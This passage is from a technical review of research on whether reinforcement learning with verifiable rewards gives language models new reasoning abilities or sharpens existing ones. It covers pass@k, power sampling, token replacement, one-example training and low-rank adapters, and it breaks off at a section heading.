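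Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had failed in all 256 initial attempts. The model became able to solve some of them early in training, but it later lost the ability to solve a larger number of problems. They argue that a fall in overall pass@256 therefore doesn't show that the model learned nothing. The objection is sound, although 256 failures don't prove that the model was unable to solve a problem before training.

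A base model's success at very large k is also weak evidence that it can solve a problem reliably. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) shows that as k grows, pass@k approaches the share of problems the model has any nonzero chance of solving. Suppose training raises a model's success rate on a problem from 0.1 percent to 90 percent. With 4,096 attempts, the base model would have a 98 percent chance of solving the problem at least once, so its pass@k would be almost the same as the trained model's.

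The paper proposes a measure called Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model solves with probability at least τ. Pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ, and at k = 256 the mean of τ under those weights is about 0.4 percent. Whether the base model "catches up" therefore depends on how low a success rate counts as being able to solve a problem. A rate of 0.4 percent may well be enough under the sampling definition of latent behavior, but it is not enough for someone who needs the right answer on the first attempt.

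### Why training loses some solutions

A trained model can also fall behind because its answers have become more alike. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity of meaning and style and the randomness of the first token all fell consistently during reinforcement learning. Repeated sampling works best when attempts differ, so less variety can lower pass@k even if the model has learned something new.

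Yuan and colleagues explain why the usual training procedure does little to prevent this. If one of eight rollouts solves a problem, the estimated success rate is 12.5 percent, and at that rate at least one success in 256 attempts is almost certain. Further training on that problem can improve pass@1 but can barely improve pass@256. It can also concentrate probability on the common solutions and, because the model uses the same parameters for every problem, make rare solutions to other problems less likely.

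In their experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, most of the benefit came early. Between the fifth and twentieth passes over the training data, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 percent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 percent. This suggests that much of the loss at large k comes from continuing to train after accuracy has leveled off, and is not a necessary result of the gain in accuracy. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* provides similar evidence. A base model that used the trained model's token at a few positions solved 67.5 percent of AIME problems in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4 percent for the trained model.

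The losses fall mainly on problems that the base model seldom solves. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, grouped problems by the base model's success rate before training Qwen2.5-7B with three random seeds. After GRPO training, the model no longer solved some problems in a "boundary" group, where the base model had succeeded on roughly 0.2 to 10 percent of attempts. Most sets of eight rollouts contain no correct answer to the harder problems in this range, so those problems contribute little to training while updates from easier ones keep changing the model.

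But training improves performance on some hard problems. Yang found two AIME 2024 problems that the same base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After a long reinforcement learning run, the resulting model, ProRL-1.5B, solved one of them 105 times and the other zero times. Across the models he tested, performance on hard problems improved on average, and 2 to 3 percent of all problems accounted for the entire drop in pass@k at large k.

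On these lost problems, the trained models usually finished their reasoning and repeatedly gave the same wrong answer. For the two 1.5-billion-parameter models that Yang studied most closely, a single wrong answer made up 51 to 58 percent of the attempts. Yang then gave ProRL-1.5B the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution by the base model to continue, and ProRL-1.5B reached the right answer only 17 percent of the time.

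These results help explain an earlier test in which Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its outputs were as random as the base model's. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. Pass@k improved slightly, but the trained model still scored below the base model at large k. Extra randomness can vary the wording and steps of an answer, but it helps little on problems where training has made a particular mistake dominant.

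Yang also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. He trained four versions with GRPO for 100 updates and one on 1,405 written solutions. In 256 attempts, the base model gave an average of 18.2 different answers per problem, the GRPO versions gave 4.0 to 4.4, and the supervised version gave 8.6. He then tested all of them on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts each.

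The GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around k = 200 and were between 10 and 17 problems behind at k = 4,096. Those final deficits were small enough to be compatible with no difference, although one version showed a statistically supported loss at intermediate k. The supervised version stayed ahead of the base model throughout and finished with a lead of 24 problems. The experiment supports the contrast that Yue and colleagues drew between learning from outside solutions and learning from a model's own attempts. It also shows that the losses from GRPO can be small compared with its gain in single-attempt accuracy, which was about 23 points in the version with groups of eight.

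### How the test conditions change the result

Whether a base model catches up with its trained version can depend on the sampling temperature. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) compared Qwen3-4B with Polaris-4B, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, on AIME 2025. At a single temperature, adding samples narrowed the gap, but the base model never caught up. When the researchers pooled samples from several temperatures, each model failed on only three problems, and two of those problems were the same for both. Testing at a single temperature could therefore have made the base model seem unable to produce solutions that it could produce.

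Prompts and scoring rules also affect the results. Yue and colleagues gave base models no worked examples, even though base models often format answers badly without them. This made the comparison consistent, but it probably lowered the base models' scores at small k. Yuan and colleagues found that their base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored higher on every benchmark when the scorer accepted a correct answer in any marked box in the response. Part of the improvement from reinforcement learning may therefore come from learning to present answers in the expected form.

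Limits on response length can have an even larger effect, because a model that runs out of space before giving an answer gets no credit. Yang tested DeepScaleR-1.5B and its base model on the same 1,000 problems with three limits:

| Limit per response | Base responses cut off | Trained responses cut off | Does the base model overtake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 tokens | 30.6% | 12.2% | No, up to k = 64 |
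| About 16,000 tokens | 15.5% | 1.9% | Apparently, but the evidence is inconclusive |
| About 32,000 tokens | 5.6% | 0.4% | Yes |

With the shortest limit, the trained model seemed to keep its lead, partly because the base model often reached the limit before finishing its answer. In another comparison, the base model Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to stop properly on 78 percent of its attempts, and its trained version stayed ahead at every k up to 128. A trained model may lead in such cases mainly because it learned to finish its answers, so the lead doesn't show that it learned to solve new kinds of problems.

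### How far the newer evidence reaches

Yang also retested four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues had used, including the 32-billion-parameter one. He required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead at some smaller k and behind at some larger one, and his test accounted for the reuse of the same answers in estimates at neighboring values of k. All four base models appeared to overtake their trained versions, at values between k = 25 and k = 74. But only the 7-billion-parameter pair met his standard, and that result was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons.

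This does not refute the original finding. The three Qwen base models still led by about 2 points at k = 128, in the direction Yue and colleagues reported, and Yang notes that 1,000 problems are often too few to confirm a difference that small. His problems also came from different sources and did not include Minerva. But the result means that a visible crossing of two curves is weaker evidence than it appears.

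The evidence was clearer but mixed on the 1,060 competition problems with the longest response limit. Two trained models with 1.5 billion parameters beat their base models by 8 and 11 points at k = 1 but trailed them by about 2 points at k = 128. There was no clear evidence of a loss for two trained models with 7 billion parameters, and one of them, AceReason-7B, was still 0.8 points ahead at k = 128. The larger models came from different training runs, so size alone may not explain the difference.

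Results also vary in other recent work. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) tested five starting models, including Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. Ordinary RLVR raised pass@256 on some benchmarks and lowered it on others, and the average was slightly lower than before training. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested recall of facts. Trained models had a substantial lead up to k = 64, but it narrowed toward k = 256, which suggests that training made facts the models already stored easier to retrieve. By contrast, *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) found in a small test of models that use a search tool that the trained model's lead grew with k on questions requiring one search to build on another.

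The mathematics comparisons only cover models with up to 32 billion parameters, and many of the training runs are short. Yue and colleagues tracked the decline over a GRPO run of 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. Longer training might cause further losses at large k, as it did in that run, or give a model time to build on solutions that were initially too rare to sample. Neither result can be assumed for the largest current models. Developers train these with far more computing power and often don't release the base models needed for comparison.

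## Can the gain be reproduced without training the base model?

A base model's high pass@k is little help to someone who can't tell which of its samples is correct. A stricter test of the sharpening view is whether the base model can match the trained model's single-attempt accuracy without any reward. If training only sharpens the base model's output distribution, a better way of sampling from the base model should produce the same gain.

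### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed a method of this kind called power sampling. It aims to draw whole responses from the base model's distribution raised to a power α:

new probability = (base probability)^α ÷ Z

As before, Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. With α = 4, the paper's usual setting, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. The method uses no answer key, so it works only if more likely responses are correct more often.

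Lowering the temperature also favors likely text, but it applies the power to one token at a time. Suppose one response begins with word A and has a probability of 40 percent, while three others begin with word B and have 20 percent each. Low-temperature sampling with the same power of 4 first adds up the probabilities for each first word and then raises the totals to that power. This gives 0.4^4 for A and 0.6^4 for B, so it picks A 16 percent of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete response to the power before adding them up, which gives 0.4^4 for A and 3 × 0.2^4 for B, so it picks A 84 percent of the time.

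Computing Z would require summing over every possible response. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two responses' probabilities. The sampler generates 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then randomly keeps either the old or the new version, with odds that favor the one more likely under the base model. After ten rewrites, it adds another 192 tokens and repeats. In total, it generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

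The table shows single-attempt accuracy for two of their models on MATH-500 and on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 49.8% | 32.9% | 32.9% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 62.8% | 51.2% | 52.4% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 70.6% | 57.3% | 62.2% |
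| GRPO on mathematics | 78.5% | 74.0% | 53.7% | 56.1% |

Power sampling recovered about 86 percent of GRPO's gain on MATH-500 and did better than GRPO on programming, which was not part of the GRPO training. This is good evidence for the weak form of the sharpening view. But sampling at low temperature alone recovered 67 percent of the MATH-500 gain for the first model and 54 percent for the second, so power sampling was not needed for much of the improvement.

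### Is likelier text more often correct?

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that practical samplers don't really draw from the power distribution. They mostly keep whichever text is most likely, and changing α has little effect. The paper also tested a cruder method that generates 16 responses in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most likely and copies them. With Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, this method scored 70.0 percent, compared with 70.6 percent for *Power-SMC* (2026), a faster successor to the original sampler.

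Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution. By the formula for the penalized optimum, reinforcement learning would reach this distribution if the reward were proportional to the log-probability of the response under the base model. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B improved by 3 points over low-temperature sampling on MATH-500. The base version collapsed into very short responses, because each additional token can only lower a response's total probability. RLVR often makes responses longer, as it did for R1-Zero, so it can't simply be moving the model toward this distribution.

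A higher power also increases the probability of common mistakes. *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers* (2026) reports that power sampling increased the total probability of correct answers but increased the probability of the strongest wrong answer even more, which can make majority voting less accurate. *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the best power differs from question to question.

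### A test on harder problems

*What RL Brings to Reasoning* compared power sampling with other explanations of the gain on the same problems. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO for 460 steps and drew 16 answers to each of 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Training raised single-attempt accuracy from 10.0 to 19.3 percent.

On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 points for three base models, while training added about 13 points for each. The gains from power sampling are much smaller than those Karan and Du reported, partly because ordinary sampling in this comparison already used a reduced temperature of 0.6.

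On AIME, power sampling brought no consistent gain. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 9.6 percent on the 2024 exam with power sampling and 10.0 percent with ordinary sampling. On the 2025 exam, it scored 13.8 percent with power sampling and 9.6 percent with ordinary sampling, but always choosing the most likely token did about as well, at 13.3 percent. An 8-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with power sampling on both exams. The share of responses without a final answer also rose from 12 to 22 percent.

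Some of this failure may come from the sampler. The researchers kept Karan and Du's settings of 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block, but allowed responses of up to 8,192 tokens. That implies blocks of 512 tokens instead of 192, and larger blocks generally need more rewrites.

Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, argue that rewriting from random points wastes effort, because the power distribution differs from the base distribution mainly at a few points where the next token is uncertain. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tested a related idea and found that the base model's confidence predicted very well where training had changed the next-token probabilities most. But applying power sampling only at those points still gave 9.8 percent on AIME, so the base model's uncertainty helped locate the important choices but did not indicate which token to choose.

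The base model's samples contained many correct solutions. In a larger run, it solved 20.8 percent of the problems at least once in four attempts, slightly more than the trained model solved in one. A perfect method for choosing among four base-model answers would therefore have matched the trained model's single-attempt accuracy. Even a majority vote among 16 base-model answers was right on 20 of the 120 problems (16.7 percent), which recovered about 70 percent of the gain from training. A majority vote among the trained model's answers was right on 31.

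Power sampling's failure on AIME is therefore evidence that likelihood is a poor way to find correct responses, but not that training gave the model solutions it could not already sample. Unlike power sampling, RLVR learns from an answer key.

### Borrowing tokens from the trained model

To find where in a response the gain arises, the researchers built a hybrid that runs both models on the same text. If both models have the same most likely next token, the hybrid samples from the base model. Otherwise, it uses the trained model's most likely token. These substitutions occurred at about 4 percent of positions and raised AIME accuracy to 18.4 percent, recovering 90.5 percent of the gain from training (95 percent confidence interval, 77 to 109 percent). On MATH-500, the hybrid recovered 87 to 107 percent of the gain across three pairs of models.

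One AIME problem shows how a token from the trained model can redirect a solution. The problem asks how many pairs of integers satisfy an equation, and the solutions fall into two families of 51 and 67 pairs. The base model failed in all 16 attempts. In one hybrid response, the trained model supplied 84 of the 2,085 tokens and the base model supplied the rest. When the total had reached 118, the base model's most likely next token would have started a new section, but the trained model's token, "Wait", was used instead. The text that followed, most of it from the base model, was a check for overlap, which showed that both families contained (0, 0) and led to the correct answer of 117.

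The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. The table shows pass@k on the 120 AIME problems in the larger run.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

At k = 256, the trained model no longer led the base model, as in many earlier comparisons. The hybrid's lead over the trained model was statistically significant, but its lead over the base model fell just short of significance. A mixture that took 92 percent of its complete responses from the trained model and the rest from the base model reached only 61.5 percent, so mixing complete responses from the two models doesn't explain the hybrid's result. Each method got the same number of attempts, but the hybrid has to run two models at every step.

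Other experiments also traced the gain to a small share of token positions. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. For one version, replacing about 38 of the base model's tokens per response with the trained model's raised the base model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 8 to 25 percent. Replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens per response with the base model's erased the gain. DAPO-32B, which had improved much more, required 280 replacements to reproduce its gain and 173 to erase it.

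*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) reports that replacing the base model's tokens with the trained model's wherever the two differed reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly. The design nearly guarantees this result, because both models always chose their most likely token, so correcting every difference recreates the trained model's response. The control is more informative because it shows that the particular choice of token mattered. Random substitutes from the base model's 20 most likely tokens brought no improvement. The trained model's choice was nearly always among the base model's five most likely tokens.

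Akgül and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning selects among existing options and does not add capabilities. But a response can be very unlikely even if each of its tokens is plausible. The AIME hybrid borrowed about 250 tokens per response, and many of them only changed the wording. If just ten mattered and the base model would choose each one 20 percent of the time, it would produce all ten in about one response in ten million. The base model may reach the answer far more often by other routes, but the replacement experiments don't measure how often.

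Token replacement can also work when the guiding model was trained on another model's solutions. *Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (2026) used a Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to guide its base model. Replacing about 20 percent of the tokens recovered about 91 percent of the gap in pass@8 between the two models. Successful replacement therefore shows where two models differ and how much of the remaining work the base model can do, but not that the base model would have chosen the decisive tokens by itself.

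### The effect of the opening word

Every response from the AIME hybrid began with "Alright", the trained model's usual first word. Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" and letting it write the rest raised its accuracy from 10.0 to 13.2 percent, which was 35 percent of the gain.

The researchers then kept this opening and, wherever the two models disagreed, used the base model's most likely token instead of sampling one. Accuracy rose only to 14.7 percent, compared with 18.4 percent when they used the trained model's tokens. Most of the benefit after the opening therefore came from the trained model's specific tokens rather than from avoiding unlikely ones.

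An opening can have a much larger effect in other models. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) made Olmo-3-7B begin its responses with a period, two line breaks and "Okay". Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42 to 78 percent. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75 percent.

Wang and colleagues found this opening without a trained model or an answer key. They listed 20 openings the base model was likely to produce and chose the one that led to the most agreement among the model's answers to 30 training problems. In a separate GRPO run, the probability of that opening rose from 14 to 65 percent. This is stronger evidence of elicitation than token replacement, because the search used nothing from reinforcement learning.

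Olmo's training data is public, so the team could also test where the effect came from. "Okay" begins 83 percent of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo's mid-training data, the curated, task-focused text used late in pretraining. The team replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token sample of this data and repeated the mid-training. The resulting model scored 37.2 percent on MATH-500 when it had to begin with "Chicken" after the same punctuation, while a model trained on the unedited data scored 2.4 percent with that opening. The word's effect therefore depended on the text it had accompanied in the data rather than on its meaning.

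These results don't extend to every model. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B among those they tried. Opening with "Alright" brought Qwen3-14B up to the level of its trained version, even on AIME 2024, but that version had trained on a different and probably easier set of problems than Qwen3-4B had. More demanding training may improve choices later in a response in ways that an opening can't.

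### Does training teach when to use a reasoning step?

The trained Qwen3-4B model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. But adding the word by a fixed rule made the base model worse. Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model began a new section right after a formula lowered its AIME accuracy to 4.5 percent. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most likely tokens, and all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong.

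Wang and colleagues found that timing matters for "Okay" too. Adding it at the start of the first or second paragraph raised Olmo's accuracy on MATH-500 from 38 percent to about 70 percent, but adding it to a later paragraph lowered it to between 23 and 30 percent.

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested whether training mainly teaches this timing. They grouped the sentences in each trained model's reasoning into 5 to 15 categories by patterns in the model's internal activity. For each category, they found a steering vector, a direction that makes the base model more likely to take that kind of step when added to its internal activity.

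The base model then wrote the solutions. Where the two models preferred different next tokens, the trained model's internal activity determined which vector to add. Unlike in the token-replacement experiments, the trained model supplied no text.

This procedure steered between 5 and 12 percent of tokens and recovered an average of 76 percent of the accuracy gap for models in the Open-Reasoner-Zero family, which were trained through reinforcement learning alone. It recovered only 11 percent for models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Choosing the category at random reduced recovery to between 20 and 28 percent in the two pairs tested, and random vectors made the base model worse. These results fit the earlier finding by Chen and colleagues that reinforcement learning mostly changes which reasoning pattern a model selects.

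Larger models did worse than the average on harder problems. On MATH-500, steering recovered 95 percent of the gap for the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters), but only 50 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model and 60 percent for the 32-billion-parameter model. Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the figure for distilled models may be low because they failed to find good vectors, not because the skills are absent.

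The vectors contain some information from training, because the researchers optimized them to make the base model predict the trained model's next tokens. The trained model also chose when to steer and toward which kind of step. The experiment is good evidence that these base models can carry out many of the steps their trained versions use. But solving a problem also requires knowing when to check a result or change approach, and that knowledge came from the trained model.

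## Why can one training example or a few parameters be enough?

If reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it can already carry out, it should need very little training data. Researchers have tested this by training on a single problem and by adjusting only a handful of parameters. Some Qwen models lose little accuracy under either restriction. These results seem to support a more general argument for the sharpening view, that models can't learn anything complex from pass-or-fail rewards because the rewards carry too little information.

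### Training on one problem

*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (Wang, Yang et al., 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with GRPO on a single mathematics problem. Each batch contained 128 copies of the problem, and the model generated eight responses to each copy, for a total of 1,024 rollouts per step. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 36.0 to 73.6 percent, the same score the model reached after training on 1,209 problems. Average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6 percent to 35.7 with one problem, 35.9 with 1,209 and 36.7 with 7,500.

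These figures come from whichever checkpoint had the best average on the same six benchmarks, so they somewhat overstate every run's performance. The team also needed the larger dataset to choose the problem, since they first trained on all 1,209 problems and ranked them by how much the model's accuracy on each one varied. But the choice did not matter very much. Of the 14 problems they tried individually, 12 raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 28 to 38 points. The other two raised it by 18 and 9 points, even though the model almost never produced their stored answers and so rarely earned a reward.

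The problem the team studied most closely is to find the wind speed that produces a certain pressure on a sail. The base model usually got every step right up to the last one, a cube root. The answer stored with the problem, 12.8, is slightly wrong, since the cube root is about 12.7. In 128 samples, the base model answered 12.7 about 58 percent of the time and 12.8 about 6 percent of the time. The model had little mathematics to learn from this problem, yet training on it raised the model's MATH-500 accuracy to 72.8 percent.

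Much of the gain came from learning to give an answer in the expected format. When Wang and colleagues trained on the sail problem and rewarded any response in which the verifier could find a final answer, right or wrong, MATH-500 accuracy rose to 65.4 percent. About 80 percent of the gain on MATH-500, and two-thirds of the gain across the six benchmarks, therefore required no information about which answers were correct. Training for 20 steps with no reward, only a bonus for less predictable text, raised accuracy to 63.4 percent.

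Format here includes whether the model finishes without repeating itself, as well as where it writes its answer. The base model boxed its answer, as required, on only 60 percent of MATH-500 problems, and up to 40 percent of its responses ended in repetition. Its accuracy was about 36 percent even when a second language model looked for a correct answer anywhere in the response, so most of its failures came from not finding the correct answer rather than from leaving out the box. After 60 training steps, 97 percent of responses contained a boxed answer and accuracy was 69.8 percent. The next 1,800 steps added about four points.

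The team also got part of the gain without any training, by putting the sail problem and a solution the model had written into the prompt as an example. Qwen2.5-Math-7B then scored 75.4 percent on MATH-500, compared with 51.0 percent without the example and 79.2 percent after RLVR on the same problem. The smaller model reached 59.0 percent with the example in its prompt. Since a prompt changes no weights, this is direct evidence that the 7-billion-parameter model already had much of the ability.

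### Gains after the problem is solved

Within 100 steps, the model was solving the sail problem almost every time, but its test scores kept rising. Its six-benchmark average rose by 3.4 points between steps 100 and 1,540. When the model was trained on the problem behind the 73.6 percent result, the average rose by 9.9 points between steps 500 and 2,000.

GRPO provides no learning signal when every response in a group is correct, so these later gains depended on occasional mistakes. The bonus for less predictable text kept causing some mistakes, and without it, test scores improved little after about step 150. Even rare mistakes have a strong effect, because a single wrong response in a group of eight has an advantage of about −2.6. Wang and colleagues suggest that the solved problem limits how the model's writing can change, because training penalizes any new way of writing that leads to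 a wrong answer. They leave a rigorous test of this idea to future work.

Late in training, the model's responses to the sail problem mixed the correct calculation with multilingual gibberish, but its responses to test problems remained readable and accurate. The later gains, which are much smaller than the early ones, are hard to explain by formatting because nearly all MATH-500 responses already contained a boxed answer by step 60.

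### Other models and other subjects

The table shows the average score on six benchmarks for each of five starting models, after training on the sail problem and after training on the full set.

| Starting model | Before training | One problem | 1,209 problems | Share of the full-set gain from one problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.6% | 35.0% | 35.9% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.4% | 40.2% | 42.8% | 87% |
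| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.0% | 15.0% | 22.0% | 65% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 37.4% | 44.3% | 49.1% | 59% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.5% | 19.0% | 19.8% | 65% |

Training on one problem worked nearly as well as training on the full set only in the two models that Alibaba had specialized for mathematics. Llama gained so little from either set that the ratio of its two gains means little. The team had chosen the problem using Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, so other problems might suit other models better. Adding a second problem took Llama to 21.0 percent, slightly above its result with the full set.

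Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *One Sample to Rule Them All*, tried the same approach beyond mathematics. They had language models write problems that combine several sciences, then trained Qwen2.5-7B on one of these problems for 140 steps. The problem was to calculate how many photons of a certain wavelength it takes to break all the hydrogen bonds between the two strands of a short DNA sequence. The model's average score across subjects rose from 6.4 to 30.8 percent. Its scores rose from 4.4 to 20.6 percent in physics, from 4.4 to 15.7 percent in chemistry and from 5.1 to 54.2 percent in biology. Training on a selected set of more than 1,000 mathematics problems instead raised the average to 25.0 percent.

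One question about DNA can't have taught the model that much biology. A single prealgebra problem did almost as well, with an average of 29.2 percent and a biology score of 51.7 percent. The reference answer to the DNA problem also appears to be wrong. With the constants given in the question, the bonds require 600 kilojoules per mole and two photons supply 598.5, so the answer should be three photons, not two. The low starting scores suggest that much of the gain came from learning to give usable answers. MMLU-Pro, one of the benchmarks, offers up to ten options per question, so random guessing would score about 10 percent. A base model that scores 5 percent in biology is probably failing to give a usable answer to many questions it has the knowledge to answer.

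### How much information do the rewards carry?

The low-information argument generalizes from such cases to all training with pass-or-fail rewards:

1. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit per rollout.
2. A training run therefore receives little information from its rewards.
3. A complex new skill would require more information than that.
4. The skill must therefore have been in the model before the run.

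John Schulman derives the limit of one bit per rollout in Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025). He treats each rollout as a message about an unknown reward function. A policy-gradient update is the advantage multiplied by the direction that makes the rollout more likely. That direction depends only on the model and the text it generated, so only the advantage can carry information about the reward function. If each reward is either pass or fail, a group of 16 rollouts provides at most 16 bits.

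The actual amount is usually smaller. If rollouts pass with probability p, each reward carries on average

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. This equals 1 when half the rollouts pass, about 0.08 when 1 percent pass, and zero when none do. Schulman notes that the limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, because an algorithm that also learns to predict its environment could extract more from each episode.

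The table gives the budget for 60 steps on the sail problem and for a hypothetical run of a million rollouts, 16 on each of 62,500 problems.

| Run | Rollouts | Limit at one bit each | Tighter estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One repeated problem | 61,440 | 7.7 kilobytes | About 4 bits |
| 62,500 different problems | 1,000,000 | 125 kilobytes | 10 kilobytes if 1 percent pass |

The estimate for the repeated problem is low because every reward depends on the same stored answer. Anyone who knew that answer could work out all 61,440 rewards from the rollouts, so the rewards together can't carry more information than the answer does. The base model already gives 12.8 in 6.3 percent of its samples, so learning that this is the accepted answer provides log₂(1 ÷ 0.063), or about 4 bits. More steps on the same problem would not raise this figure.

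Those few bits still affected the result. The model's best MATH-500 score was 74.8 percent when the stored answer was 12.8, but only 57.0 percent when Wang and colleagues changed it to 4, which the model could learn to give. With a stored answer that the model never produced, it reached 64.4 percent, about the same as with no reward.

The million-rollout run receives little information by the standards of pretraining. Thinking Machines estimates that ordinary text carries roughly one bit per token, so a million rollouts carry at most about as much information as a million tokens, or several novels. Pretraining uses tens of trillions of tokens. But a million bits is 125 kilobytes, and a skill can take far less than that to write down. A sorting program takes a few hundred bytes, and a simple chess program a few kilobytes.

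### How few parameters can training change?

Another way to limit what a model can absorb is to restrict which of its numbers training can change. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a small correction to each weight matrix:

new matrix = original matrix + B × A

B is a tall, thin matrix and A is a short, wide one. The rank is the number of columns in B, so a rank-1 correction is the product of one column and one row. Even at rank 1, an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B has about 2.5 million parameters, according to *How Low Can You Go* (2026).

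Thinking Machines found that rank-1 adapters matched full training when they applied reinforcement learning to Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics. This is expected, because reinforcement learning gives the model little information to store. A run with 10,000 problems and 32 rollouts per problem provides at most 320,000 bits, one per rollout, and the adapter has 3 million parameters to store them.

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*. Their method splits each weight matrix into its main directions and recombines them using fixed random matrices. Training adjusts only how much of each random matrix to add, and all layers can share these amounts. With GRPO and 13 trainable parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 76 to 91 percent on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning with the same 13 parameters reached only 83 percent.

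The size of this gain is uncertain, because another table in the paper puts the untrained model at 88.2 percent on GSM8K, which would leave a gain of only a few points. The results on harder problems are more informative. Training 13 parameters on difficult competition problems raised the average score on six benchmarks from 40.3 to 50.1 percent, about two-thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion parameters. Training 196 parameters produced 87 percent of the gain from training all of them.

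This is better evidence for the sharpening view than a count of rewards. Thirteen parameters of 16 bits each can store at most 208 bits, or 26 bytes, however long the training. Anything else the trained model needs to solve the problems must come from its original weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge and that training changed only its style, for example by making its answers longer.

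The number of parameters needed also depends on the model. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and training fewer than five parameters barely improved them. Larger models generally needed fewer parameters. All the tests were in mathematics, so it is unclear whether such small changes would be enough for other tasks.

Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, split the total change that full training made to each weight matrix into separate directions. They kept only the largest one, scaled it up to match the size of the whole change and added it to the base model. They report that models rebuilt with this rank-1 update reached over 99 percent of the trained models' accuracy. They describe this as recovering over 99 percent of the gains, which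 would be harder to achieve. If a base model scored 60 percent and its trained version 80, a rebuilt model that scored 79.2 percent would have 99 percent of the trained model's accuracy but only 96 percent of the gain.

Models trained by supervised fine-tuning or distillation needed many more directions. In models trained with reinforcement learning, the main direction also changed so steadily that later checkpoints could be predicted from early ones. This suggests that later training mostly continues a change that began early. That change may still contain a lot of information, because a rank-1 update to every matrix involves millions of numbers.

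The smaller directions also matter for other abilities. In *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026) removed them from a trained Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. Its score fell from 53 to 47 percent on an instruction-following benchmark and from 87 to 82 percent on a safety benchmark. Part of these drops may come from scaling up the direction that remained.

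In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) compared LoRA adapters of different ranks for Qwen3-8B on a set of very hard mathematics problems. Accuracy was 79.3 percent at rank 1, 73.1 percent at rank 64 and 4.7 percent at rank 128. The training settings probably caused the collapse, since Thinking Machines used a different setup and saw no collapse at high rank. A different type of adapter reached 84.0 percent, higher than LoRA at rank 1.

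The starting model mattered much more than the choice among low ranks. With the same procedure, the best LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B and Apertus-8B scored below 3 percent. One possible reason is that these models rarely solved the training problems, so their rewards carried almost no information, whatever the size of the adapter.

### Does a small signal rule out a new skill?

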